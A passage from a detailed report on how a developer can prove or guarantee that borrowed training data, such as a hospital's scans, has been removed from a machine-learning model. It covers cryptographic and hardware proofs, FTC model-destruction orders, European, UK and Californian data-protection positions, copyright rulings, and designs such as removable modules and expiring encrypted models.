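3. When the data owner requests deletion, the enclave removes the record's fingerprint and discards every checkpoint that the record affected. It then retrains using only the records still on the list.
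4. When someone queries the model, the enclave signs a statement that links the answer to the latest model.

A developer could unlearn the data from one model but keep answering queries with another, a trick that Eisenhofer and colleagues do not address. Nobody could check every answer by hand, so as a last step Weng and colleagues add a second enclave that monitors the answers and reports any failure.

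They tested the system on a shard of 56,073 shopping records, with a model of roughly 77,000 weights that reached 95.14% accuracy. The extra records inside the enclave took up about 3 megabytes, compared with 135 megabytes for the data and checkpoints. The model has over a thousand times as many weights as Eisenhofer and colleagues' largest network, but far fewer than the hospital's model.

The widely used version of SGX at the time gave programs about 94 megabytes of protected memory, less than the 100 megabytes that the hospital model's weights alone take up. Weng and colleagues left training on graphics processors, which large networks need, for future work. Newer server processors protect far more memory, and Nvidia's graphics processors have offered attestation since the H100 generation. An attested retraining run for a model the size of the hospital's is therefore much more plausible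 now than a cryptographic proof of the same run.

In exchange, the hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume the programs in the enclave have no bugs. Weng and colleagues also exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as a program's timing or memory use.

Either kind of proof lets the hospital replace a duty it can't observe with one it can. The policy would require the developer to send a valid proof by the deadline:

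(developer, within(90, Efst((sendProof, {(object, model), (data, scans)}))))

If the developer supplies no valid proof, it has broken the rule, and the hospital doesn't need a statistical test to show this. A1 then matters only for what the proof does not cover.

### Copies that no proof covers

The developer could send a valid proof on day 90 and keep the old model on a spare drive. The proof shows that the developer created a new model without the scans, and trusted hardware can show that the new model answers the queries, but neither shows what happened to the old weights. Copies may also remain in checkpoints, in backups or at clinics that installed the model during the loan. If the developer distilled the old model into another one, the student model also depends on the scans, and the proof does not cover it.

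Both proof systems explicitly exclude part of this problem. Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol treats a scan that returns under a new identifier as a new record, so the proof of non-membership does not cover it. Weng and colleagues do not consider copied data or models because, they argue, storage costs money. That reason is weak for the hospital, since a 100-megabyte model costs almost nothing to store.

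Better proofs would not rule out a hidden copy, because anyone can copy ordinary digital data without leaving a trace in the original. To prove that no copy exists, the developer would have to account for every device that could hold one. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention proofs of secure erasure, which researchers have developed for small embedded devices. A verifier can send such a device enough random data to fill its memory and then ask for all of it back. If the device returns it all, its memory had no room left for the old contents. This works for one device with a known amount of memory, but the device may have sent its old contents elsewhere beforehand.

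Unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state is physically impossible to copy. Broadbent and Islam (2020), in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion*, use this to let a recipient prove that it has deleted an encrypted message. The recipient performs a measurement that destroys the information in the particles carrying the message and produces a certificate. After that, even someone with the key can't read the message. But the recipient has to delete the message before decrypting it. A developer has to decrypt the scans to train on them, and can then copy them like any other data.

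The methods differ in what they show about the model that the developer submits for checking, who can check it and what that person has to trust:

| Method | What it can show | Who can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked scans with false labels | Whether the model still responds to the mark | The hospital, through ordinary queries | That the developer did not remove only the mark or answer with a different model |
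| Randomly drawn pattern, ranked against alternatives | That the model depends on the scans, with a known rate of false accusations | The hospital, or a court if the hospital recorded its draw in advance | That the draw was random and the developer did not know the pattern |
| Membership inference without a random draw | Grounds for suspicion | Anyone with the scans and access to the model's outputs | That the comparison data is a fair match |
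| Reconstruction from the weights | That the weights still hold recognisable scans | A third party with the weights | The third party |
| Training log | That the listed data could have produced the model | An auditor with the checkpoints and all the training data | That nobody has found a better way to forge steps |
| Cryptographic proof | That the developer ran the agreed program on the committed records | Anyone with the commitments and the proof | The cryptography and the unlearning method |
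| Trusted hardware | That the agreed program ran, and that the new model gives the answers | Anyone who can check the chip's signature | The chip's manufacturer, the programs and the unlearning method |

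## What do regulators, courts and data contracts require of the model?

Regulators and courts rarely ask a developer for technical proof that a model has unlearned data. The strictest orders come from the United States and require a company to destroy the whole model and swear that it has done so. European data protection authorities and California's legislature ask whether personal data can come out of the model. If it can, they treat the weights as another place where the data is stored. None of them separately requires developers to remove the data's influence on the model.

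### Orders to destroy the model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo storage app, Ever, applied facial recognition to users' pictures. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about this feature and had used their photos to develop facial recognition technology. The case is unusually close to the hospital's because Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

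The FTC approved its final order against Everalbum on 6 May 2021, according to DisputeSoft's *FTC Orders Everalbum to Destroy Illegally Obtained Facial Recognition Algorithms*. The order gave the company 30 days to delete photos and videos from closed accounts. Everalbum had 90 days to delete face embeddings, the lists of numbers that software calculates from a face to recognise it, unless the user had consented to them. It also had 90 days to destroy any "Affected Work Product", the FTC's term for models or algorithms developed wholly or partly from the biometric information of Ever's users. For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

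This wording depends on how a model was made, regardless of what it now contains. If it applied to the hospital's loan, the developer would have to destroy its model even though 90,000 of the 100,000 scans came from elsewhere. Certified unlearning would not change this, because the unlearned model would still have been developed partly from the hospital's scans. The developer should be able to keep a model retrained on the other 90,000 scans, as well as the 18 sharded models that never used the hospital's data. The rule is crude, but an investigator can apply it by reading training records, without analyzing the weights.

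The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook profiles, already covered algorithms that originated from those profiles. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) was therefore mistaken in thinking that the Everalbum order was the first to require a company to delete work derived from improperly obtained data. The Everalbum order did change how the FTC treated an ordinary technology company. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* points out that the FTC had let Google and YouTube keep algorithms trained on data they had allegedly collected from children unlawfully. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order "an important course correction".

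Later orders extended the remedy. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo weight-loss app had collected from children without proper parental consent. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled a case about facial recognition cameras that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images and any models or algorithms derived from them, and again had to confirm this under oath. It also had to tell third parties that had received the images or models to delete them. In January 2025, the FTC finalised an order requiring the location-data broker Gravy Analytics to delete historic location data and the products it had developed from that data.

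The instruction to third parties matters for the hospital because clinics may have installed the developer's model during the loan. Rite Aid could pass on the demand and ask for written confirmation, but it couldn't search other companies' computers.

Everalbum's financial loss may have been small. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse* notes that the company owed no damages or civil penalties unless it broke the order. Everalbum, by then trading as Paravision, told reporters that it had already released a new recognition model in September 2020 that used no Ever users' data. The hospital's developer could do the same by training a replacement before day 90. That would help stop the use of the scans, but would do much less to take away what the developer gained from misusing them. Everalbum, for example, had years to build a business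 before it had to give up the old models.

### When data protection law reaches the weights

Articles 17 and 28 of the GDPR can require an organisation to delete personal data, but neither mentions trained models. The right to erasure in Article 17 applies, for example, when an organisation no longer needs somebody's data or when the person withdraws consent. There is an exception for scientific research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. Article 28 is closer to the hospital's contract. It requires a company that processes personal data on another organisation's behalf to delete or return the data when the service ends, and to delete existing copies. This would apply if the developer trained the model for the hospital and on its instructions. A developer building its own product would normally be a "controller", with its own duties under the law.

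The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

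This differs from UK Biobank's condition that nobody can extract participant-level data. The Board lists membership inference among the attacks a model should withstand. A diagnostic model might therefore raise doubts even if nobody could recover a scan from it. If all the hospital's scans came from cancer patients, learning that a person's scan was in the collection would reveal the diagnosis.

In the opinion, the Board also expects the developer to document why its model is anonymous, whereas in the hospital's audit the auditor has to discover the breach. If a regulator can't confirm from the evidence that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no one has extracted anything from the model.

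The Board says that when a developer has unlawfully trained a model on personal data, regulators may fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to delete the unlawfully processed data. If deleting only that data is not possible, they may order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that the order is proportionate. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

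If an unlawfully trained model is anonymous, however, meaning that it no longer contains personal data, the Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to its later operation. The developer may still be liable for the unlawful training. But the scans' remaining influence on the weights is not itself a reason to delete the model, whereas the Everalbum wording would require its deletion.

Regulators disagree about whether models can contain personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models do not store personal data, so erasure requests could apply only to a system's inputs and outputs. The extraction results for books such as *1984* make that hard to accept as a general rule.

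Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), on its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025. The report's observations on AI technologies have sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimisation, but none on erasure. The report describes a voluntary process in which the regulator tries to influence products before they process any data. That is a sensible time to intervene on a model, because a developer who uses separate shards has to set them up before training starts.

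Ordinary erasure receives more attention than erasure from trained models. McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose* reports that 32 European authorities examined how organisations handled ordinary erasure in 2025, and that 764 organisations answered a questionnaire. An organisation would find it harder to describe a deletion routine for model weights in such a questionnaire than one for customer records.

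### The UK regulator's position

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has been more explicit about models. In a 2024 consultation, developers told it that retraining a model to erase personal data was impractical and that output filters should be enough. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* rejected this as a general answer, because filters "do not actually remove the data from the model". Organisations must be able to handle requests about their training data, and about the model itself if it contains personal data. The ICO added that their processing might be unlawful if they lack effective tools for this.

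It did not specify which tools would be effective. Respondents mostly discussed the theory of machine unlearning, and developers provided no clear, verifiable evidence about practical measures.

In October 2026, the ICO announced that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the changes include clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. The programme originally included xAI too, but the ICO paused its work with xAI when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

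Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples of companies changing their documents. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, and Apple agreed to add details about its training data and filters to its assessments. Neither example involves removing a person's data from a model. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, writes that the ICO accepts that such removal is one of the problems still unsolved. The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance, and it is raising these challenges with the government.

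The regulator has therefore stated a duty that covers the model's weights without ensuring that developers have a way to fulfil it. The duty may also apply to more models than developers would like. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reports that the ICO is concerned about growing evidence that people can extract training data, including email signatures and passwords. Each successful extraction makes it harder for a developer to argue that its model contains no personal data.

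### California's rule

California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". Examples include compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information. A consumer's right to deletion can therefore extend to a model.

The word "capable" means that a model could count as containing personal information even if it has never disclosed any, so a developer may not be able to rely on a filter that has blocked every disclosure so far. But the text refers to AI systems, and a developer could argue that a system includes its filters. On that argument, the same weights might count as containing personal information when the developer gives them to a clinic but not when it keeps them behind a filter. The Act largely exempts medical records that other health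 privacy laws cover, so the hospital probably could not rely on it for its scans.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

Two courts considered a related question in copyright law within a week of each other. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the models' weights. Copyright law covers copies in any form, so the lyrics counted as copies even though they existed only as probabilities spread over many numbers.

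OpenAI relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining. The court accepted that the exception could cover copies made to prepare training data, but held that it did not cover lyrics that stayed in the finished model. Such copies go beyond analysing the text and interfere with the right holders' ability to exploit their work. GEMA won an injunction and the right to information and damages. The judgment was open to appeal.

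An output filter could stop ChatGPT from printing the lyrics, but on the court's reasoning the model itself would still contain unlawful copies. OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the weights or stop using the models in Germany. Removing the lyrics is a narrower task than removing all their influence, because the model could still describe what the songs are about and keep whatever it had learned about German from them.

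The English High Court reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its main claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It argued instead that Stability AI had imported an infringing copy by making its image generator, Stable Diffusion, available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an "infringing copy". But an infringing copy must contain, or have once contained, a copy of the work, and she found that Stable Diffusion's weights never had, even though training had exposed them to Getty's pictures. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

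Both courts' findings could be right about their own facts, because models memorise some items and not others. The Munich court considered lyrics that the models could reproduce. In London, Getty did not argue that the weights stored its pictures, and the judge decided the case on that basis. Neither court treated a work's influence on the weights as enough, by itself, to make the model a copy. The English ruling is especially clear on this, because nobody disputed that training on images had shaped the weights.

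The decisions are useful to the hospital mainly as examples of how a court might approach the evidence. The hospital could have a strong case if it extracted recognisable scans from the model, but a weak one if it could show only that the developer had trained on them. A contract can avoid this problem by defining what "delete" requires of the model.

### What contracts say when the project ends

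A 2025 notice from the US National Institutes of Health bars researchers from keeping generative models trained on the agency's controlled-access data after the project closes. As in the FTC's orders, the requirement depends on which data the researchers used, so they can't keep the model by showing that it leaks nothing.

The notice would not settle the hospital's example, because a diagnostic model that only labels scans is not generative. The agency's general agreement requires researchers to destroy all copies of the data and "data derivatives" when a project closes, although they may keep what the law, their institution or a journal requires. It is less clear whether a trained classifier counts as a derivative. The original data does not appear in the classifier's outputs, but the developer could not have produced the weights without that data.

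UK Biobank takes the opposite approach with its condition on extraction. This protects useful research, but someone has to judge how hard an attacker will try. A researcher who runs the standard attacks when the project ends may conclude in good faith that the data can't be extracted, and be proved wrong a year later.

PhysioNet, a repository of de-identified hospital records and chest X-rays, takes a middle course. It asks users to treat models derived from its sensitive collections as sensitive too, and to share them under the same agreement as the source data. The data's usage policy then also applies to the model, much as Zhao and colleagues proposed. This limits who can attack the model, but it does not end the use of the data.

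The European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing medical data, sets a legal deadline for deletion. When its rules on research access begin to apply in 2029, researchers will work with records in a secure environment, and the records there must be deleted within six months after the permit expires. Researchers may take out only non-personal data, so a model trained inside would presumably have to pass an anonymity test before it left. It is better to check then than after the developer has distributed the model.

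*Making Data Sharing Work in the EU*, a post by six researchers on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, points out that the regulation gives no guidance on what to do when health data turns out to be unlawful after somebody has trained a model on it. The researchers fear that authorities will invalidate whole datasets or models, and recommend machine unlearning as a more targeted remedy. Unlearning is realistic for a sharded or retrained model, but not yet for most large language models.

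### What penalties can and cannot achieve

All these rules depend on punishing breaches, which is how Hilty and colleagues proposed to enforce duties that a provider can't observe. The FTC's version relies on a named person swearing that the model is gone, so it doesn't need a test of the weights. If the statement is false, that person can be prosecuted for perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under US law. An engineer asked to hide a copy would know that a colleague could report it.

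The FTC can also demand reports and documents long after the deadline, since its orders usually last 20 years. A company that violates an order faces a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. Keeping a forbidden model for a year could therefore cost over $18 million. That would deter many companies, but perhaps not one whose model earns billions.

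A sworn statement can also allow for conflicting duties. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Consent Order Provides Insight on Conspicuous Disclosure* describes an order that lets a company keep information it must preserve for a court or another authority. The company has to specify what it is keeping and why, then send another sworn statement within 30 days after the duty to preserve it ends. Pretschner and colleagues' automatic monitor excludes such conflicts.

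The hospital has weaker means. It can sue for damages, seek an injunction or refuse to lend to the developer again, but it can't impose a fine or compel testimony whenever it chooses. Suppose that secretly keeping the model is worth £2 million to the developer and that the hospital has a 5% chance of finding out. A penalty would then have to exceed £40 million to deter the developer. English courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest, and they might well refuse to enforce one of £40 million for a loan of 10,000 scans. If audits and access to training records raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty just above £4 million would be enough. Technical evidence is therefore useful even when it falls short of proof, because a higher chance of discovery lets the hospital rely on a smaller penalty, which a court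 is more likely to uphold.

Penalties work poorly against a developer that has no money left. Cambridge Analytica, for example, had filed for bankruptcy before the FTC issued its order. Penalties also do little to prevent honest mistakes. A developer that runs an unlearning method and sees good test scores may sincerely but wrongly swear that the scans' influence is gone. Perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, so the threat of prosecution gives that developer no reason to check more carefully. A sworn statement that influence has been removed is only as reliable as the unlearning method used. A statement that the developer has destroyed the model and its backups is easier to trust, because the person signing it can know whether it is true.

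## Can a system be built so that the duty can be met?

A developer can make the duty much easier to meet by deciding before training how it will delete the data. Some designs confine the scans' influence to something a program can find and erase, such as database entries, a separate group of weights or an encryption key. One such design gives each provider its own SISA shards. The alternatives below differ in their drawbacks and in what remains after deletion.

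### Keeping the data out of the weights

If the developer never trains on the borrowed data, there is nothing to remove from the weights. The developer can instead keep the data in a separate store that the model reads from when it runs. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) describe an early language model of this kind. They trained its 1.3 billion weights only on public-domain and permissively licensed material, and put restricted text in the store.

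In the more successful of their two versions, the store has one entry for every token of restricted text. The entry pairs that token with a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers that represents the text before it. When the model runs, it turns the current text into a vector, finds the closest entries and calculates which next tokens they suggest. It then mixes the two predictions:

P(next token) = λ × P(from the weights) + (1 − λ) × P(from the store)

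Here λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. To delete a document, the developer removes its entries. The document then cannot contribute to any prediction.

Min and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On eight kinds of text outside the training data, the store lowered average perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0. Pythia, a similar model trained mostly on restricted text, scored 11.3. On clinical notes, the store lowered perplexity from 19.0 to 6.6, well below Pythia's 13.1. As expected, deleting the other six books from the store raised average perplexity on a Harry Potter book from 12.9 to 16.5, close to the 17.4 of the model with no store.

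The store slows the model considerably and takes up a lot of space. At 32 bits per number, a 300-token report would need about 2.5 megabytes before compression.

A diagnostic model can use a similar store for scans. An encoder, a network already trained on other images, turns each scan into a vector, and the developer stores the vector with its diagnosis. To classify a new scan, the system finds the most similar vectors and combines their diagnoses by vote. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) describes deletion from such a store as perfect unlearning, but deletion does not achieve this if the encoder was trained on the deleted images.

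Doerrich, Archut and colleagues tried this on medical images in *Integrating kNN with Foundation Models for Adaptable and Privacy-Aware Image Classification* (2024), using an encoder with no medical training. The store correctly classified 89.9% of chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, compared with 98.1% for a conventional network trained on X-rays, or about 63 errors instead of 12 on the 624 test images. For skin cancer, the store scored 69.8%, compared with 62.1% for a conventional network. The effect on accuracy of keeping scans out of the weights therefore depends heavily on how well a general encoder suits the task.

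### What deleted entries leave behind

A fact deleted from the store may still survive in the weights or in other entries. This matters for limited memory language models, which learn during training to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) reports that a developer can make such a model forget facts by deleting their entries, without changing the weights or using the retain set. However, the developer must annotate the training text beforehand. A newer version, *Co-LMLM* (2026), passes TOFU's usual threshold after deletion and keeps its other abilities.

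Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked 12,228 deletions across 13 databases. After each deletion, they asked the model about the deleted fact with the database switched off and again with it on. With the database off, the model answered correctly only 0.11% of the time. This suggests that the weights held very few of the facts, though relearning tests on other models have shown that weights can hold facts that never appear in answers.

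With the database on, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases on the original database and in 13.6% on databases to which Raeesi and Roed had added paraphrased entries. The model had answered only about a third of those questions correctly before deletion, so roughly 40% of its correct answers survived, because it could get them from neighbouring entries. An entry about the seat of the US government, for example, can reveal the capital after the entry for the capital has been deleted. Similarly, a hospital would have to ask for the deletion of any follow-up letter that repeats a patient's diagnosis.

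The database software may also keep entries that it reports as deleted. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 entries from Chroma, the database that Doerrich and colleagues used. Searches no longer returned the entries, but all 500 vectors were still in the index file. Copies can also survive in backups.

A vector can reveal a lot about the scan it was made from. Chakraborttii and colleagues used deleted vectors to recover about half of the surnames in made-up patient records and the correct tissue type for every microscope image they tested. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which are full of shorthand.

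They propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key when the data must be deleted. Afterwards they could not recover any personal details, and the step took 0.005 milliseconds per entry, or about a twentieth of a second for 10,000 scans. This works only if the key is actually erased. An ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common database program, can leave the key readable on the disk, so they recommend keeping keys in protected hardware.

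### Giving each provider a removable module

If the developer needs to train on the scans, it can put what the model learns from them in a separate module. FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), does this for several data owners at once. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, give the expiry of data rights as one reason for wanting to remove a module. The method works as follows:

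1. Ai2 trains a public model with 7 billion weights on public text and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the model's feed-forward networks, which contain a large share of its weights. The duplicate is the owner's "expert".
3. The owner trains the expert on its own data, next to the original networks. All the public weights stay frozen. Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the experts work together later even though no one has trained them together.
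4. The owner also trains a router vector, which scores how well the expert suits each token.
5. Ai2 combines the experts and router vectors into one model. For each token, the model uses the four experts with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs.
6. To remove an owner's data, Ai2 deletes that owner's expert and router vector.

Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets standing in for private ones. The combined model averaged 52.4 on a set of 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its other scores barely changed.

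Separation has drawbacks. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while an unrestricted model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. Running several experts also takes more computing for each answer.

Deleting an expert removes all of the owner's influence only if no shared part of the model has learned from the owner's data. FlexOlmo's basic version meets this condition, but it no longer does if an optional step is added. In that step, each owner may pick public documents that resemble its private data, and Ai2 then uses everyone's selections to adjust all the router vectors together. After an owner leaves, the other owners' vectors therefore still reflect its selection. Ai2 could repeat the adjustment without that selection. It could also skip the step, but skipping it would lower the average score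 from 52.4 to 51.3.

The router vector must also be deleted because, as *MetaMoE* (2026) points out, its starting value is the average of vectors computed from the owner's private documents, which reveals something about them. Deletion also has to account for anything made with a module. In *FederatedFactory* (2026), each participant contributes a module that generates artificial training data for a shared classifier. Removing a participant means deleting its module, discarding the artificial data and retraining the classifier.

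A module can leak its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave models the opening words of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many each model completed almost exactly. The public model, which was not trained on the documents, completed 0.1%, the mathematics expert alone 1.6%, and the full FlexOlmo 0.7%. The researchers recommend training the expert with differential privacy if the data is sensitive.

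An adapter is a smaller alternative to an expert. It is a set of extra weights that adjusts a frozen model. In tests reported in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), adapters worked about as well as training a separate model for each subject. Results generally got worse when more than one adapter was active, which would be a problem for a developer that borrows from several hospitals.

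### Steering influence into chosen weights

Gradient routing, introduced in 2024, trains shared and removable weights at the same time. It uses labels on the training data to decide which weights each example may change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, which treats three groups of data differently:

- For data the developer may have to remove, the program calculates the gradient as usual but sets it to zero for the shared weights. Only the removable weights change.
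- For data labelled as safe to keep, the program switches the removable weights off, so only the shared weights change.
- For unlabelled data, the program trains all the weights normally.

To delete the data, the developer sets the removable weights to zero. The 2024 version blocked gradients at the network's activations, which disrupted training more and let more of the data's influence reach the shared weights.

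Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, then removed the weights reserved for Spanish. To test the effect of missing labels, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, which they call "leakage", is about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models.

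They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The model took 350 steps of further training to relearn it, the same as a model trained without biology and related subjects, and seven times as many as a model treated with RMU. The method made training on other subjects about 5–6% less efficient. Both models were very small by current standards.

These results concern whole subjects, and low leakage does not mean that the shared weights are independent of particular records. A record can still influence them indirectly. Suppose a model's prediction is u + v, where u is a shared weight and v is a removable one. Both start at 0, and η is 0.5 as before. The hospital's scan has the correct value 1, so its gradient is −1. Masking allows only v to change, and it rises to 0.5. The next scan comes from elsewhere and has the correct value 3. It is unlabelled, so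 both weights are updated. The prediction is now 0.5 and the gradient is −2.5, so each weight rises by 1.25. Setting v to zero leaves u at 1.25, but without the hospital's scan u would have reached 1.5.

If the program had switched v off for the scan from elsewhere, u would have reached exactly 1.5. Shilov and colleagues left unlabelled 75–90% of the data they wanted to keep, so this indirect route was open for most of their training. The hospital's developer could close the route by labelling everything except the borrowed scans as safe to keep, because it has a complete list of those scans. The shared weights would then learn nothing from the scans, and the design would amount to a frozen model with a module.

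Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, adds a removable module for each subject but deliberately lets the subject's data also update the shared weights directly some of the time, because this improves the model while the module is in place. In their main experiment, the probability of such an update was 50%. If the developer used that setting for 50 passes through the hospital's 10,000 scans, about 250,000 of the 500,000 uses of a scan would change the shared weights.

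After removal, GRAM models with up to 5 billion weights performed much like models that had never seen the subject. That may be enough for controlling access to dangerous knowledge, which is what Roland and colleagues designed GRAM to do, but it does not satisfy a contract that requires the model not to depend on the scans.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) aims more narrowly to steer the memorisation of repeated documents into neurons that the developer can later drop. The model keeps the general patterns it learned from those documents. Dropping the neurons raised the loss on repeated stories from almost zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so some memorisation probably remained. This approach is closer to UK Biobank's condition on extraction than to deletion.

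### Letting the whole model expire

All these designs leave the developer with files it could copy before deleting them. To prevent this, the hospital could require that nobody ever hold the weights in readable form. Training would take place on attested hardware, which would encrypt the weights and every checkpoint before saving them. Clinics would send new scans to the hardware and receive only diagnoses. On day 90, the key would be destroyed.

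It would be safest for a neutral third party to hold the key, so that the hospital could not end the loan early. Each morning the key holder would check the hardware's attestation and send it the key, and each evening the hardware would erase its copy. On the evening of day 90, the key holder would erase the original. This arrangement comes close to meeting the assumptions behind the Eraser, the monitor rule that deletes files at a deadline:

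| The Eraser assumes that | In the expiring model |
|---|---|
| The data stays in a secure store | Only encrypted weights leave the hardware |
| The developer can't alter the monitor or its clock | Attestation reveals a changed program, and the key holder keeps the date |
| The monitor is running on the right day | A machine that is off on day 90 never receives the key again |
| The monitor can cause deletion, and no other rule forbids it | Erasing a key is easy, but a duty to keep the model could still conflict |
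| Deletion covers every copy | All copies and backups become unreadable together |
| The hospital knows what the machine is running | Attestation provides this |
| No copy leaves by an uncontrolled route | True of the weights but not of the answers |

Parts of such a system already exist. Wagner (2024), in *Trustworthy Distributed Usage Control Enforcement in Heterogeneous Trusted Computing Environments*, built a usage control system in which a recipient that interferes with any component loses its right to use the data. The system works across three kinds of trusted hardware, which would help if clinics had different machines. Wagner tested it in a manufacturing scenario, but training a neural network would require attesting a larger and more complicated program.

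The main weakness is that the developer could collect enough of the model's diagnoses to distil it into another model, which would keep working after the key was gone. The key holder could limit the number of queries, but a useful diagnostic service has to answer many of them.

When the model expires, the developer loses everything the model learned, including from the 90,000 scans that came from elsewhere. If training and testing take 30 days, the developer has only 60 days to use the model. An expiring model therefore suits a clinical trial or a screening campaign with a fixed end much better than a commercial product.

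### Two policies for the hospital's loan

With a removable module, the developer could train a base model on its other 90,000 scans before the loan starts. It would freeze the base and train a module on the hospital's 10,000 scans. This takes the same total number of steps as training on everything together. The policy could have two parts:

always(not(Efst((train, {(object, base), (data, scans)}))))

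after(90, always(isOnlyIn(d, reports)))

The first formula forbids training the base on the scans. The second requires that, from 1 April, no container hold any scan d, except the reports clinics have already written. Even under the strict tracking rule that earlier required deleting the whole model, only the module has to be deleted, because the program that trains on the scans can write only to the module's file. An Eraser can therefore meet the duty by deleting the scans, the module and any copies it can find.

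This also solves the problem of the second hospital, whose scans the developer must delete on day 60. The base has already learned from them, and the developer doesn't need them again on day 90. Zhao and colleagues want software to be able to check policies from several sources at once, which is easier when each provider's module has its own policy and date.

Verification is also simpler. The developer can publish a hash of the base before receiving the scans. If the model in use after day 90 has the same hash, its weights cannot depend on the scans, so nobody needs a proof of unlearning. A clinic or the developer could still have a hidden copy of the module.

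For an expiring model, the policy can be a simple condition on access to the key, together with a ban on exporting readable weights:

allowed(developer, loanKey, read) ⇒ today ≤ day 90

always(not(Efst((export, {(object, weights), (form, unencrypted)}))))

A monitor can enforce both by blocking, because it has to withhold a key rather than ensure deletion. Even UCON_ABC, which has no obligations after use, can express the first.

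The hospital and the developer could also combine the two designs by running the base and module together on attested hardware and encrypting only the module. After day 90, the developer would keep the base, and any copies of the module would be unreadable.

### When nobody knows what will be withdrawn

One objection to planning ahead is that providers rarely know, when they release data, which records they will have to withdraw. Patients change their minds, and a hospital may discover months later that some consent forms were invalid. To prepare for every possibility, the developer would need a separate module for each patient, and ten thousand modules each trained on one scan would be close to useless.

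"Delete after use" largely avoids this objection because the contract specifies both the records and the date before training begins. The developer needs only one module for the whole loan, and can remove it early if the hospital cancels. The objection still applies to a patient who withdraws partway through, and the designs handle that very differently:

| Design | The loan ends on day 90 | One patient withdraws on day 40 |
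|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | Delete all 10,000 entries | Delete that patient's entries |
| Module for the hospital | Delete the module | Retrain the module without the patient's scans |
| Gradient routing | Set the removable weights to zero | Retrain, because the removable weights mix all the patients |
| Expiring model | Destroy the key | Retrain the whole model, or wait for day 90 |

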